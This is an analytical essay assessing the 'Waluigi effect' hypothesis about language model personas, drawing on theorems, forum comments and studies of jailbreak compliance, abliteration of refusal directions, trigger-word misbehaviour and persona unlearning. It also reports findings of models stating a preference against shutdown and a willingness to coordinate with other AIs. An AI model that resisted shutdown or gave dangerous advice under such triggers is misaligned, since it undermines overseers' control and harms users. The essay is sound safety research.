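The commenter's original character slips half the time. With a window of 100 outputs, its collapse becomes irrelevant, because at one output per second the average wait would be far longer than the age of the universe. The length of the window has little effect on a much better imitator, because each loyal reply is such weak evidence against it, but that imitator also takes a long time to slip. The shortest waits come from a character that slips slightly more than once per window, and even then the average is at least 3.6 windows. Nardo gives no reason to expect training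 to produce characters whose slips match the window this closely. If the whole conversation fits inside the window, the model still has every output in context, and the chance of a B can't exceed the opposite character's starting weight.

One commenter doubted that limited memory fully explained the switches, because they seemed to come sooner than the size of GPT-3's context window would suggest. Another had never seen a switch and suspected that people had cherry-picked the early ones. Nardo replied that the memory limit affects only whether the switch is permanent, not how soon it comes.

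But the limit on memory doesn't make the exposed state permanent either. If the window is still ten outputs and the exposed character still says A half the time, the chatbot returns to its loyal state after ten As in a row, when the window contains no B. This takes 2,046 outputs on average, the same as the number of tosses a fair coin needs to produce ten heads in a row. The chatbot would therefore keep alternating between the two states, averaging about 2,050 outputs in the loyal state and about 2,046 in the exposed state each time. The exposed state was permanent in the commenter's version only because the commenter assumed that an exposed character stops pretending.

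Another commenter made a similar point about plots. While the context window still includes the character's good beginning, a return to good requires a story that goes from good to bad to good, which is fairly rare. Once that beginning has dropped out of the window, it requires only a story in which a bad character reforms, which is common. A third commenter reported that when a ChatGPT model wrote a story about an AI called VAUNT, the AI often took over the world by force, but in about half of the runs it turned benevolent around the thirtieth event. The commenter also noted that most attractors in machine-generated text are the endless repetitions that Nardo later allowed for, which a theory about heroes and villains doesn't predict.

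A better way to repair the argument is to assume that the model weighs evidence imperfectly. The commenter who proposed the limited window also expected most imperfections to favour the opposite character, because many small pieces of evidence are harder to keep track of than one large one. If a model with unlimited memory gave each loyal reply only a tenth of the weight it deserved (a tenth of a bit instead of one bit), the chance of ever seeing a B in the toy example would rise from 50 per cent to more than 99 per cent, and the collapse claim could be nearly true of that model. However, the commenter offered no measurement of how real models update, and an error in the other direction would make collapse less likely.

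Nardo's revision, in which the opposite characters wait for a trigger phrase, avoids the refutation but also removes the reason to expect a collapse. Such a character doesn't become more likely to slip as the conversation goes on, except that the phrase has more chances to come up.

### Is the opposite only a few bits away?

The complexity argument concerns training more directly, so it matters more for the elicitation claim. It uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces one description given another. For example, producing a list of a million random digits from nothing takes a program about as long as the list, and so does producing a second list that replaces every digit d with 9 − d. But one line of code can produce the second list from the first. Nardo claims that a character's opposite can likewise be produced from the character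 by flipping the signs of its traits.

A commenter objected that complexity always depends on the language used for the description. For a chatbot, the natural choice is the prompt, so the commenter counted tokens. A prompt that started a conversation with Picard, the starship captain from *Star Trek*, took four tokens, two for Picard and two to show that this was a conversation. Making him evil took one more token, so the sign accounted for a fifth of the prompt, or a third without the conversation tokens. In another of the commenter's examples, a 17-token prompt, the sign arguably took up more of the prompt than the traits did.

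Counting tokens is crude, but it exposes a problem with the argument. Two tokens are enough to specify a character as complicated as Picard only because the model's training data already describes him. The training data also covers politeness and rudeness, and a user can prompt a base model for either in a few words. So for most traits with a name, the hard work of locating the trait is done in pretraining, before the developer starts.

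Nardo's preferred measure already allows for this, since it uses the model's own weights. A character with weight w takes −log₂ w bits to specify, so one with a weight of 1/1024 takes ten bits. When a commenter called Kolmogorov complexity a fake framework here, Nardo agreed that the correct explanation needed the weight-based measure and that the step connecting the two was missing. Nardo expected them to agree in the limit up to a constant, and thought it unlikely that the constant would spoil the explanation. But a constant could easily be larger than the quantity in dispute, which may be only a few bits.

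Even if we grant that the opposite is cheap to describe, the elicitation claim doesn't follow. The complexity argument establishes that

bits(opposite, given the intended character) < bits(opposite on its own)

while the elicitation claim requires that

bits(opposite, after training) < bits(opposite, before training)

The first inequality compares two descriptions, and the second compares two models. Suppose the intended character and its opposite each have a weight of about one in a million in the base model, so that each takes 20 bits to specify, and that turning one into the other takes a single bit. Training then raises the weight of the intended character to 99 per cent. The opposite can have at most the remaining 1 per cent, so specifying it takes at least 6.6 bits, not one. Although the two descriptions are still one bit apart, the opposite has become much easier to reach if it has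 all of that 1 per cent, and harder to reach, at 30 bits, if training has pushed it down to one in a billion.

The best defense of the argument is that training gives the user an existing persona to refer to. A developer might specify a persona in hundreds of pages of guidelines, and a user could then ask for the reverse of how the chatbot normally behaves. That short request picks out a character that would have taken many pages to describe to the base model. Training doesn't shorten the request for a simple trait like rudeness, because a user can ask the base model to be rude in just as few words. So the defense works poorly for simple traits, where the argument is easy to test, and best for elaborate personas, where it is hard to test because they have no opposite that everyone would recognize.

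One commenter suspected that fine-tuning only steers knowledge the base model already has, since pretraining involves far more training steps. They couldn't see how favouring replies with more of the desired trait would make a model more inclined toward the opposite trait if the training contained no examples of it. They made an exception for training in which people deliberately provoke the model into behaving badly, because the opposite trait does appear there, although the purpose is to discourage it.

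### A theorem about Waluigi

Three years after Nardo's post, Lee, Kondor and Ngo gave the hypothesis a proper mathematical treatment in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper describes a model as a combination of components, each a probability distribution over possible outcomes, such as the next token.

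The components combine differently from Nardo's characters. In simulator theory, the model averages the characters' probabilities. Lee and colleagues multiply the probabilities instead, raising each to the power of its weight, and then rescale so that the total is 1:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × …

Here o is an outcome and the weights β add up to 1. This is called a logarithmic pool because it averages the logarithms of the probabilities. It suits language models because their last layer adds scores before converting them into probabilities, and adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities.

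If one component gives a rude reply a probability of 0.1 per cent and another gives it 50 per cent, their equally weighted average is 25 per cent. The logarithmic pool with the same weights gives only about 3 per cent, because a very low probability from one component keeps the combined probability low. So the Waluigi of this paper pulls every output slightly in its direction, rather than being a hidden character who sometimes speaks. The paper also proves that simple averaging can never make some components better off without making others worse off, by its own measure of their welfare, and it concentrates on the logarithmic pool for that reason. Its main result about Waluigi therefore doesn't formalize Nardo's mixture, though it uses the same names.

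The paper defines "opposite" precisely, which Nardo's post never did. Each component has a profile, which lists the log-probability it gives each outcome minus its own average log-probability. Two components are anti-aligned if their profiles are negatively correlated, with each outcome weighted by the probability the whole model gives it. This definition is clear but very broad. Any negative correlation is enough, so a component that prefers to answer in French could count as the Waluigi of a polite one.

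Theorem 19 supposes that somebody increases the weight of the intended character by δ while keeping the overall change in the model's log-probabilities within a limit ε. If the extra weight alone would change the model by more than ε, then something has to push back. The theorem puts a lower bound on how much of this must come from anti-aligned components. In the simplest case, the opposite character is an exact mirror image of the intended one and the extra weight comes from a neutral component. Leaving out a small error term, the bound is then

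rise in the opposite's weight ≥ δ − ε/‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the size of the intended character's profile, or roughly how opinionated it is.

A chatbot with only two possible replies, polite and rude, illustrates this. The intended character is polite 99 per cent of the time, the opposite character is rude 99 per cent of the time, and a neutral component is polite half the time. With weights of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 respectively, the chatbot is rude 13.7 per cent of the time, and ‖v‖ is about 1.58. If the developer moves 0.10 of weight from the neutral component to the intended character, the rate of rude replies falls to 9.1 per cent. The theorem's first-order measure of this change in the model is about 0.16.

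If the developer makes the same increase but allows a change of only 0.04, the bound becomes 0.10 − 0.04/1.58, so the opposite character's weight must rise by about 0.075. The new weights are 0.60, 0.175 and 0.225, and the chatbot is rude 12.4 per cent of the time. If the allowed change is 0.16 or more, the bound falls to zero, so the opposite character needn't gain any weight.

The theorem therefore guarantees an increase in the opposite character's weight only when overall behaviour changes less than the added weight on the intended character would imply. Lee and colleagues give two reasons to expect a small limit on this change. Developers often penalize a model for moving far from its original behaviour during fine-tuning, and a small enough change preserves a decomposition in which every component benefits. The second reason requires at least three possible outcomes, so the two-reply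 chatbot illustrates the bound but not that reason. Whether real post-training stays within such a limit is an empirical question, though a developer who trains a chatbot to be polite usually wants its behaviour to change.

The offsetting change can also come from a harmless component. If the chatbot had a second polite component, the developer could give the intended character its 0.10 of weight by taking 0.075 from that component and 0.025 from the neutral one. The overall change would stay within the limit, and the opposite character would gain nothing. The general form of the theorem includes a term that accounts for this.

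The paper also states a simpler special case, with only one anti-aligned component, where no other component loses weight. It concludes that the weight of "Waluigi" must rise if the limit is small enough. But the changes in weight must add up to zero, so if the intended character gains weight and no other component loses any, Waluigi must lose weight. That makes the overall change larger than the limit allows, so the conditions can never all hold. The general bound still holds, but it needs some aligned or neutral component to lose weight, as the neutral one does in the example above.

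In that example, the opposite character's weight rose from 0.10 to 0.175, yet rude replies became rarer. The theorem also doesn't describe what happens when a user then tries to provoke the chatbot. Using it to support the elicitation claim would require showing that a component with more weight in the pool is easier to bring out with a prompt.

### How many characters are in there?

In the same example, the opposite character is a mirror image of the intended one, so their weights partly cancel. Weights of 0.60 for the intended character, 0.175 for the opposite and 0.225 for the neutral component give the same chatbot as weights of 0.425, zero and 0.575. The chatbot before the change is the same as one with weights of 0.40, zero and 0.60. Under this description, the developer moved a little weight from the neutral component to the intended character, and neither version contains a Waluigi.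 Both descriptions give every reply the same probability, so the chatbot's replies can't be used to tell which is correct.

This applies to more than mirror images. Theorem 11 of the paper proves that any model that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different components. Theorem 12 shows that, with mild conditions on the weights, a person can choose some of the components in advance and construct others so that together they reproduce the model. For example, someone could choose a pirate as one component of a customer-service chatbot and then work out what the others would have to be. Lee and colleagues regard this freedom as a strength, because an agent may have any number of overlapping goals. But it also means that the existence of a decomposition with a Waluigi in it isn't evidence that the model contains one.

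Nardo saw the same difficulty in simulator theory, because a model can be divided into weighted characters in more than one way. In the comments under *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo wrote that this makes the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial", and summarized a chapter on the problem from a forthcoming report. The chapter compares it to the preferred basis problem in quantum mechanics, where physicists can write the same state as a combination of different sets of parts, and constructs several possible solutions.

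The same output probabilities can be divided into characters in more than one way. Suppose a model outputs A 75 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent of the time. It could be an even mixture of a character that always says A and one that tosses a coin. It could also be three parts a character that always says A and one part a character that always says B, or a single character that says A 75 per cent of the time. Longer conversations can distinguish these cases, because the probability of two As in a row is 62.5 per cent in the first, 75 per cent in the second and about 56 per cent in the third. But even a complete set of probabilities for whole conversations can be divided in many ways. Claiming that the weight of the opposite character has risen therefore requires using the same rule for choosing the division before and after training.

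In a paragraph on scope, Lee and colleagues describe their analysis as a theoretical baseline and say that its components needn't correspond to any persona or circuit that a person could find inside a trained model. "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names for directions in a probability model, and the theorems apply if a model represents such components. Lee and colleagues are less cautious in the abstract, where they claim that eliciting a benevolent persona "induces an antagonistic counterpart" without mentioning the limit on change that the result depends on. They also introduce the Waluigi effect as an empirical phenomenon, citing Nardo's post and Byrnes's wiki page, but neither source includes measurements of elicitation rates before and after training.

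The paper ends by advising developers to bring out the opposite character on purpose and then suppress it. Theorem 21 shows that this achieves a strictly larger first-order reduction in bad outcomes than reinforcing the intended character, for the same limit on change. This is plausible, because a visible opposite gives the developer another direction in which to push. But the theorem concerns the best change a developer could make, so it doesn't show that ordinary training toward a trait has made the opposite easier to elicit.

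### An earlier theorem about prompts

An older result is closer to Nardo's account. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Yotam Wolf and colleagues (2023) treated a model as an average of well-behaved and badly behaved components, much as simulator theory does. They proved that, within this framework, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, and longer prompts can make it more likely. The proof requires that a prompt can distinguish the badly behaved component from the rest. When this holds, a long enough prompt can still trigger a behaviour that training has made rarer but not eliminated.

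The reasoning is the croissant example in reverse. Each sentence of the prompt is one that the badly behaved component would be more likely to have written, so its weight grows. If that component starts with a small weight w, and each sentence provides d bits of evidence in its favour, then the number of sentences needed to reach about even odds is roughly

log₂(1/w) / d

If the behaviour has a weight of one in a thousand and each sentence adds one bit of evidence for it, eliciting it takes about 10 sentences. If training cuts the weight to one in a million, it takes about 20. Training therefore makes the behaviour harder to elicit, though still possible, whereas the elicitation claim predicts that it becomes easier. The theorem also isn't specific to opposites, and would apply equally to a character with an unrelated quirk.

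Under the formula, the elicitation claim could be true if training sharpened the contrast between good and bad behaviour, so that each sentence of a prompt became stronger evidence for the bad component. If d rose from one bit to three while the weight fell to one in a million, about 7 sentences would be enough, compared with 10 before training. The behaviour would be easier to elicit even though its weight had fallen a thousandfold. Wolf and colleagues suggested that RLHF might make models easier to prompt into bad behaviour in this way. This is a better mathematical case for the elicitation claim than anything in Nardo's post, but it depends on how much d and the weight change, which can't be established by a theorem.

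## What do measured elicitation rates show?

The jailbreaks that Nardo cited have a simpler explanation than hidden opposite characters. One commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* wrote that training ChatGPT to be nice made mean replies harder to get, so people noticed each one more.

The public can see more screenshots of a chatbot being rude even as its rate of rudeness falls. Suppose an early version of a hypothetical chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day and is rude in 5 per cent of them. Those 500 rude conversations surprise nobody, so users post only one in 500, and the public sees one screenshot a day. After training, the chatbot is rude in only 0.1 per cent of conversations, but it has ten million conversations a day and users post one in 100 of the rude ones. The public now sees 100 screenshots a day, although the chatbot is 50 times less likely to be rude in any given conversation.

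Users also try harder once there is a rule to break. A base model will produce an insult without a clever prompt, but people came to treat getting one out of ChatGPT as a game. A screenshot of a success doesn't show how many people tried or how many attempts each of them made.

The commenter also gave a reason to expect training to work as intended. When the model drifts away from well-scored behaviour during RLHF, the low score makes the same drift less likely next time. Each character loses weight roughly in proportion to how often it drifts, so even an opposite character that rarely slips loses a little. Nardo had concluded that RLHF selects for the opposite character along with the intended one. If the commenter is right, RLHF selects against every opposite character that slips at all during training, but not against one that never slips.

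The elicitation rate of the opposite trait will rise after training if the elicitation claim is true and fall if the commenter is right.

### Three measures that can disagree

The elicitation rate and the effort needed to elicit a behaviour can move in different directions, just as the default rate can fall while the elicitation rate rises. Suppose a tester has 100 prompts meant to provoke rudeness. Before training, each prompt works 30 per cent of the time. After training, five prompts always work and the other 95 never do. The elicitation rate has fallen from 30 per cent to 5 per cent, which looks like a success for the developer.

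Before training, a user needed 3.3 attempts on average to get a rude reply. After training, a user who tries the prompts in random order needs about 17, but a user who has seen one of the five working prompts online needs only one attempt. Training has therefore made rudeness harder to elicit for most people, but easier for those who already know a working prompt.

Each measure also needs a baseline from before training, but even then the comparison can mislead, because training changes more than the target trait. Another of Nardo's critics complained that the post didn't separate the Waluigi effect from gains in capability. Better models understand subtler language, and fine-tuned models need less prompting to produce anything useful. Both changes would make models respond to stranger jailbreaks, regardless of which trait the developer trained.

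A base model asked to be rude may respond by adding more requests, as if it were continuing a list, whereas an assistant does what the user asked. Suppose a developer trains a base model to be a polite assistant, and rudeness on request rises from 20 per cent to 60 per cent. If success at talking like a pirate on request also rises, from 25 per cent to 70 per cent, the increase in rudeness is not strong evidence for the Waluigi effect, because the training made requested behaviours easier to elicit in general.

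### Personality tests with more and less RLHF

Nardo's experimental evidence came from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), which used language models to write the test questions. These experiments were more useful than screenshots because they compared models with different amounts of RLHF. Besides the preference for not being shut down, the summary Nardo quoted listed a willingness to give up short-term gains for long-term ones, awareness of being a language model, and a willingness to coordinate with other AIs. Most of these measures generally rose with both model size and the amount of RLHF.

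These traits may well be dangerous, but it is hard to see them as opposites of anything the developers were training. The opposite of a helpful assistant is an obstructive one. A chatbot that describes itself as a language model is correct, and a preference for staying switched on could even be a by-product of helpfulness, since a chatbot can't help anyone after it has been shut down.

The same paper also measured traits that do have recognizable opposites. The commenter who proposed the noticeability explanation pointed out that agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and extroversion went up with RLHF, while neuroticism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) went down, as did the stated desire for self-replication. One would expect nearly all of these changes from training an assistant to be helpful, and the commenter saw no sign of a reversal.

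That reading is a good answer to Nardo's use of the paper, but it doesn't refute the elicitation claim. According to the commenter, most of the questions required a single-token answer, yes or no, to whether the model would say a particular statement. The results therefore measure how often models describe themselves in a given way by default. A model could describe itself as agreeable every time and still turn nasty more easily than before when provoked. Single-token answers can't test the collapse claim either, because there is no conversation during which a collapse could happen.

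Nardo wrote in a comment that the paper shows RLHF makes the simulated characters more deceptive. The questionnaire answers can't establish that on their own, because a sincere character and a deceptive one would both deny wanting to manipulate people. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the model does outside a questionnaire.

### Twenty harmful requests

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) reports elicitation rates for the same requests before and after post-training in two small models, though its main subject is a scanner that inspects a model's internal activity for signs that somebody has removed its safety training. To check whether the scanner's results matched behaviour, Messenger sent 20 harmful requests to each of 14 models, including two base versions of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, and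 the instruction-tuned version of each. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and covered nine categories, including fraud, malware and harassment.

| Model | Compliance of base version | Compliance of instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.88 | 0.30 |

These figures fit a scoring rule that gives half a point for partial compliance. On that reading, the smaller model's score fell from 17.5 out of 20 to 6, which is far too large a change to be chance. The larger model's score fell from 15 to 11.5, which could easily be chance in a sample of 20. Both changes are in the direction the noticeability explanation predicts.

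The scoring method may exaggerate the fall, however. A program searched the first 250 characters of each reply for refusal phrases. Base models often ignore the question or drift into unrelated text, and the program would probably count such replies as compliance because they contain no refusal phrase. Messenger reports that spot checks confirmed the classification. Still, a base model scored as complying with 0.88 of harmful requests may give useful answers to far fewer, in which case the true fall is smaller than the one in the table.

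The bigger problem is that Messenger's requests were direct, and safety training is most likely to cover direct requests. Nardo's examples were prompts that get around the training by putting the model in a story. A model that refuses all 20 requests when a user asks plainly could still comply with all of them when a fictional rebel asks. Messenger's results count against the simple claim that the opposite trait becomes easier to elicit by any method, but they don't measure how well story prompts like Nardo's work.

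Compliance is also probably the wrong trait to measure. A chatbot that explains how to commit fraud because a user asked is being helpful to the wrong person. The opposite of a helpful, harmless assistant would sabotage the user's work or volunteer dangerous advice to somebody who asked for something else. And instruction tuning doesn't always aim at refusal. Mistral-7B-Instruct complied at a rate of 0.95, higher than either base model in the study, while Google's Gemma-2-9B assistant complied at 0.05. The study included no base versions of those two, so it doesn't show whether training made them more or less compliant.

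One comparison in the same data is more favorable to Nardo. Abliteration finds the internal direction a model uses for refusing and removes it from the weights, without further training. An abliterated version of the Llama-3.1-8B assistant complied at a rate of 0.93, compared with 0.75 for the base model. Someone who believes that the opposite character is only a sign change away could point out that one small edit made a fairly cautious assistant more compliant than its base model.

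But the gap is only 3.5 requests out of 20, so chance could explain it. The capability problem also applies here, since instruction tuning taught the model to answer whatever users ask, and abliteration removed the exceptions. That explanation doesn't require the training to have created or strengthened an opposite character. The result does show that elicitation can take very little effort for people who can edit the weights, however much it takes for people who can only write prompts.

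### Warnings that teach what they warn against

Nardo's pink-elephant argument holds that a model learns to expect violations wherever it sees a rule. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports a relevant experiment. Enkhbayar fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on several versions of the same insecure code, each mixed with ordinary clean code. Enkhbayar then measured how often the model wrote insecure code on new programming tasks where a flaw was possible, such as database queries.

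| What the model saw in fine-tuning | Outputs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with explicit warnings not to use it | 76.7% |
| Prose about the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, as in news or fiction | 23.3% |
| Extra clean code and no mention of flaws | 10.0% |

The warnings hardly helped. Every output from the warning-trained model also included the warning. In a literal case of the pink-elephant argument, the model had learned that warnings and bad code occur together, so it wrote "do not use" and then wrote the code.

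The experiment was small. All six rates are multiples of 1/30, which suggests 30 outputs per condition. If so, 23 outputs were insecure with warnings and 25 without. Enkhbayar calls these two rates statistically indistinguishable, but samples this small can't rule out that the warnings reduced the rate by 25 points. Both rates are convincingly higher than the untrained model's 5 out of 30. The rate after prose descriptions, 10 out of 30, is not, although that condition is more interesting for Nardo's theory because it describes the forbidden thing without demonstrating it.

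The fine-tuning also differed from how developers train an assistant. It trained the model to predict the next token, and after a warning the next tokens were always insecure code. In RLHF, the model would get a low score for writing that code. The experiment therefore tested exposure to the opposite of a desired trait, and labeling the examples did not cancel the effect. This result is useful for deciding what to put in training data, but the elicitation claim is about a model trained to write good code.

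Only the "extra clean" condition comes close to that. Its rate of insecure code fell from 16.7 per cent to 10.0 per cent. If there were 30 outputs each, that is 5 insecure outputs against 3, and a gap at least as large would appear by chance about 70 per cent of the time. The test prompts were ordinary requests for working code, so these rates measure how often the model writes insecure code by default. Nobody asked the extra-clean model for insecure code, so whether it had become more willing to write it on request is untested.

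Enkhbayar tested some prompts meant to change the behaviour. Telling the model that security didn't matter raised the rate of insecure code from 7 per cent to 20 per cent, while telling it that its training might be compromised reduced the rate to zero. Instructions to write secure code had no effect. These are elicitation rates of a sort, but there are no matching figures from the model before fine-tuning.

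The paper's account of the cause is less persuasive than its main result. In another small model, Gemma-2-2B, Enkhbayar found an internal feature associated with code execution. Its activation was between 150 and 180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and under 20 when it wrote safe code. Enkhbayar concludes that the model doesn't separate describing a flaw from committing one. But the warned outputs contained the same kind of insecure code as the unwarned ones, so we would expect a feature that responds to such code to be active in both. A better test would compare a warning followed by insecure code with a warning followed by a safe alternative.

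Some LessWrong posts from 2023 that link to Nardo's essay address related questions. *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, from June, reports that a model can produce text that its training only ever penalized. That penalty makes the method closer to RLHF than Enkhbayar's is. The result still concerns exposure, since the unwanted text has to appear in training for the model to learn it. *Early Results: Do LLMs complete false equations with false equations?*, from March, examines whether mistakes in a prompt lead to more mistakes. This bears on whether a model stays in a bad state once it is there, but it doesn't involve training toward a trait. *Pre-registering a study* followed in April. Pre-registration means publishing the predictions and method before collecting the data, which one of Nardo's critics had asked for.

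### Tying bad behaviour to a trigger word

Developers sometimes have to train on data that contains something they don't want, such as a set of good programs that includes some insecure ones. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a way to limit the damage by asking for the unwanted trait during training and no longer asking for it afterwards. In one toy experiment, the training data consisted of Spanish replies in capital letters. A model prompted for Spanish during training later wrote English in capitals, and one prompted for capitals later wrote Spanish in normal letters, though the training data contained no examples of either.

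The suggested mechanism is that a model learns only what it doesn't already predict. If the prompt asks for capitals, the model already predicts them, so training teaches only the Spanish. This fits simulator theory fairly well, because the request already accounts for the capitals. It also means that asking for a trait and training on it can offset each other, which complicates Nardo's tendency to treat prompts and training as the same kind of pressure.

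In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues tried to do the same thing with an invented word. They trained a base model of 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. The documents described AI systems that misbehave inside a special "quarantine" context, marked by a new token, and behave well outside it. After the model's ordinary training as a chat assistant, they trained it on 18,447 conversations full of dangerous financial, medical and sporting advice, each containing the new token. They hoped the model would connect the bad advice with the token and behave well without it.

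The method worked in part. Without the token, the model gave dangerous advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that had seen the same bad advice without the special documents. Training on narrow bad advice often leads to unrelated misbehaviour as well, which researchers call emergent misalignment. On six tests of other misbehaviour, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. O'Brien and colleagues then added a single ordinary English word to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, so that the assistant appeared to be in a special mode.

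| Mode named in the system prompt | Dangerous advice | Other misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The word "quarantine" brought dangerous advice back to about the level of the unprotected model. This is the clearest measured case of the default rate and the elicitation rate differing. A developer who tested only the ordinary prompt would conclude that the method had removed more than half of the bad advice, even though a user could bring it back with one word.

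The model's bad side came from the examples of dangerous advice, so the experiment again tests exposure to the opposite trait. Someone might still call the result a Waluigi effect, because the model behaves well by default and its bad side is easy to reach. O'Brien and colleagues also tested the four prompts before the model was trained on the dangerous advice, and the rates for every prompt were 0.00 for dangerous advice and 0.02 for other misbehaviour. The model had already been trained on millions of words about AIs that misbehave in quarantine and on 200,000 conversations as an assistant, but neither made it misbehave when the prompt mentioned quarantine.

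Some results support the idea that naming a rule can work against it. In a reinforcement learning version of the experiment, prompts that denied the special context often still produced misbehaviour, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. Adding more documents also stopped helping after a point. The rate of dangerous advice was 0.26 in a fresh run with 300 million tokens of documents, but 0.38 with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model may have absorbed the descriptions of misbehaviour better than the condition attached to them, a tendency other researchers call negation neglect, but they didn't test this. The explanation would fit Enkhbayar's finding about warnings.

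The method isn't robust. It worked inconsistently on a smaller model from the same family, and on a larger one it reduced other misbehaviour but made no notable difference to dangerous advice. Inoculation prompting did better on dangerous advice and about as well on the other tests. Even documents about a harmless special mode, such as one where the AI relates everything to baking, reduced misbehaviour somewhat, so part of the benefit had little to do with what the documents taught about safety.

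### Making a persona hard to elicit on request

Other researchers have tried to lower the elicitation rate directly. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, define a persona as inaccessible when no request for it succeeds beyond a small tolerance. Let E(c, x) be how strongly the model expresses the persona, from 0 to 1, when the system prompt c asks for it and the user's question is x. The persona is inaccessible if

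E(c, x) ≤ ε for every prompt c and every question x

This definition requires more than a low elicitation rate. If five prompts in a hundred work on a model, its elicitation rate is 5 per cent, but those five prompts mean it fails the definition.

Li and colleagues tested five personas: sycophantic, hallucinating (making things up with confidence), impolite, apathetic and evil. For each persona, they ran 250 tests, combining 50 questions with five wordings of the request. Another language model rated how strongly each reply expressed the persona, from 0 to 4. The researchers converted the average rating into a forgetting score, where 0 means full expression and 100 means none.

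Before any editing, an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B assistant had a forgetting score of 3.7 for impoliteness, which corresponds to an average rating of about 3.85 out of 4. Newer assistants from the Qwen and Gemma families scored 0.0. All three are polite by default but become about as rude as the scale allows when a system prompt asks them to. Post-training therefore doesn't remove the ability to be rude, which is part of what Nardo claimed. But Li and colleagues didn't test the base models, which might have been just as rude on request.

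The editing method PACE compares the model's internal state when it is prompted to be rude with its state when it is prompted to be respectful. It then changes the weights so that both prompts leave the model in nearly the same state. After this edit, the Llama assistant's forgetting score for impoliteness was 100. Its score for answering respectfully when asked to fell only slightly, from 74.6 to 73.6, and the judged quality of its replies improved. Its average on four general tests fell from 68.65 to 63.75.

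Training toward politeness made rudeness much harder to elicit on questions and wordings that the model hadn't seen in training. This is a counterexample to the elicitation claim if that claim covers every kind of training. The elicitation rate fell even though PACE uses prompts that provoke the bad behaviour, which a critic of Nardo had thought was the one kind of training that might make the opposite behaviour easier to elicit.

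The result is weaker evidence about ordinary post-training. Developers mostly reward good answers in normal conversation, whereas PACE targets the requests that elicit the bad persona. The experiment also started from a finished assistant, so if the original post-training had made rudeness easier to elicit than in the base model, the experiment would have undone that increase without revealing it.

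Li and colleagues also measured the effect of more effort, by letting an attacking language model rewrite its prompt five times for each question and keeping the strongest result. Higher scores mean less of the trait. Impoliteness stayed at 100, and apathy and evil stayed above 90, but sycophancy fell from 99.5 to 75.5 and hallucination from 90.5 to 70.5. A tester would therefore have found almost no sycophancy with one attempt per question, and a mild but definite amount with five. In a separate test, five-turn conversations barely brought the personas back, with scores of at least 86.5 throughout. That is mild evidence against a drift toward the bad persona, though the collapse claim is about longer conversations.

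Older unlearning methods gave more mixed results. The main results cover six of these methods, each tried on four personas in three models, for 72 comparisons. In 16 of them, the persona became stronger on request after training meant to remove it. Eleven of those changes were 1.5 points or less and probably mean nothing. The largest was in Gemma-4-12B, where a method that trains a model away from selected replies reduced the forgetting score for apathy from 33.4 to 18.9.

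The Gemma result is the kind of result a supporter of the hypothesis would look for, because training against apathy made apathy easier to elicit. But the same method raised Llama's forgetting score for apathy from 41.2 to 99.9 and Qwen's from 21.5 to 90.3. Singling out one bad result among 72 makes the mistake of choosing the opposite trait after seeing the data. The Gemma experiment would be worth repeating to see whether the effect is real.

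The study also shows that a model can appear to have lost a trait when it has only stopped writing coherently. In a preliminary test, one of the older methods reached a forgetting score of 73.7 for impoliteness, but only 19 of its 250 replies were coherent enough for the judge to rate. Another method trained the model to stop reproducing particular rude answers, but the model was still rude in different words. Measuring an elicitation rate therefore requires checking the quality of the replies and counting the trait rather than the exact text. Li and colleagues used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to select the training examples and to grade the results, so any systematic error in its judgments would affect both.

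### The missing comparison

A brief search in October 2026 found no study that directly tested the elicitation claim by training a model toward a trait and comparing how often the same prompts brought out the opposite trait before and after training. Perez and colleagues varied the amount of training but asked the model to describe itself. Messenger compared models before and after post-training but used direct requests, and only 20 of them. Li and colleagues measured a requested persona before and after training, but they trained the model on the requests themselves. The experiments on warnings and trigger words taught models the unwanted behaviour first.

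A different kind of before-and-after comparison suggests that the answer might vary between models. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) examines how far details of a persona change a model's answers. The experiment gave each model a persona with a country, either the USA or India, and a preference about risk, planning or social life. It then compared the country's influence when the preference was relevant to the question with its influence when the preference was irrelevant.

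Post-training reduced the country's relative influence in the Tülu, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 model families and increased it in Qwen3.5. The results for OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 were too uncertain to show a direction. None of this is evidence for or against the Waluigi effect, because countries and preferences aren't opposite traits. But post-training had opposite effects on Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, which come from the same developer. If the elicitation rate of opposite traits varies as much, careful tests of the hypothesis could reach opposite conclusions on a model and its successor.

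## Does the hypothesis apply only to base models?

Most of Nardo's explanations for the effect concern a model that imitates text. Stories contain traitors and rules appear near violations, so a good imitator will reproduce both patterns. This describes a base model well, but most users talk only to assistants, which developers have trained to behave in much the same way regardless of the surrounding text.

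A commenter under *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* argued that if the effect happens because a model behaves as a simulator, a developer can stop it by making the model behave less like one. Other writers had already claimed that RLHF breaks the simulator nature of language models.

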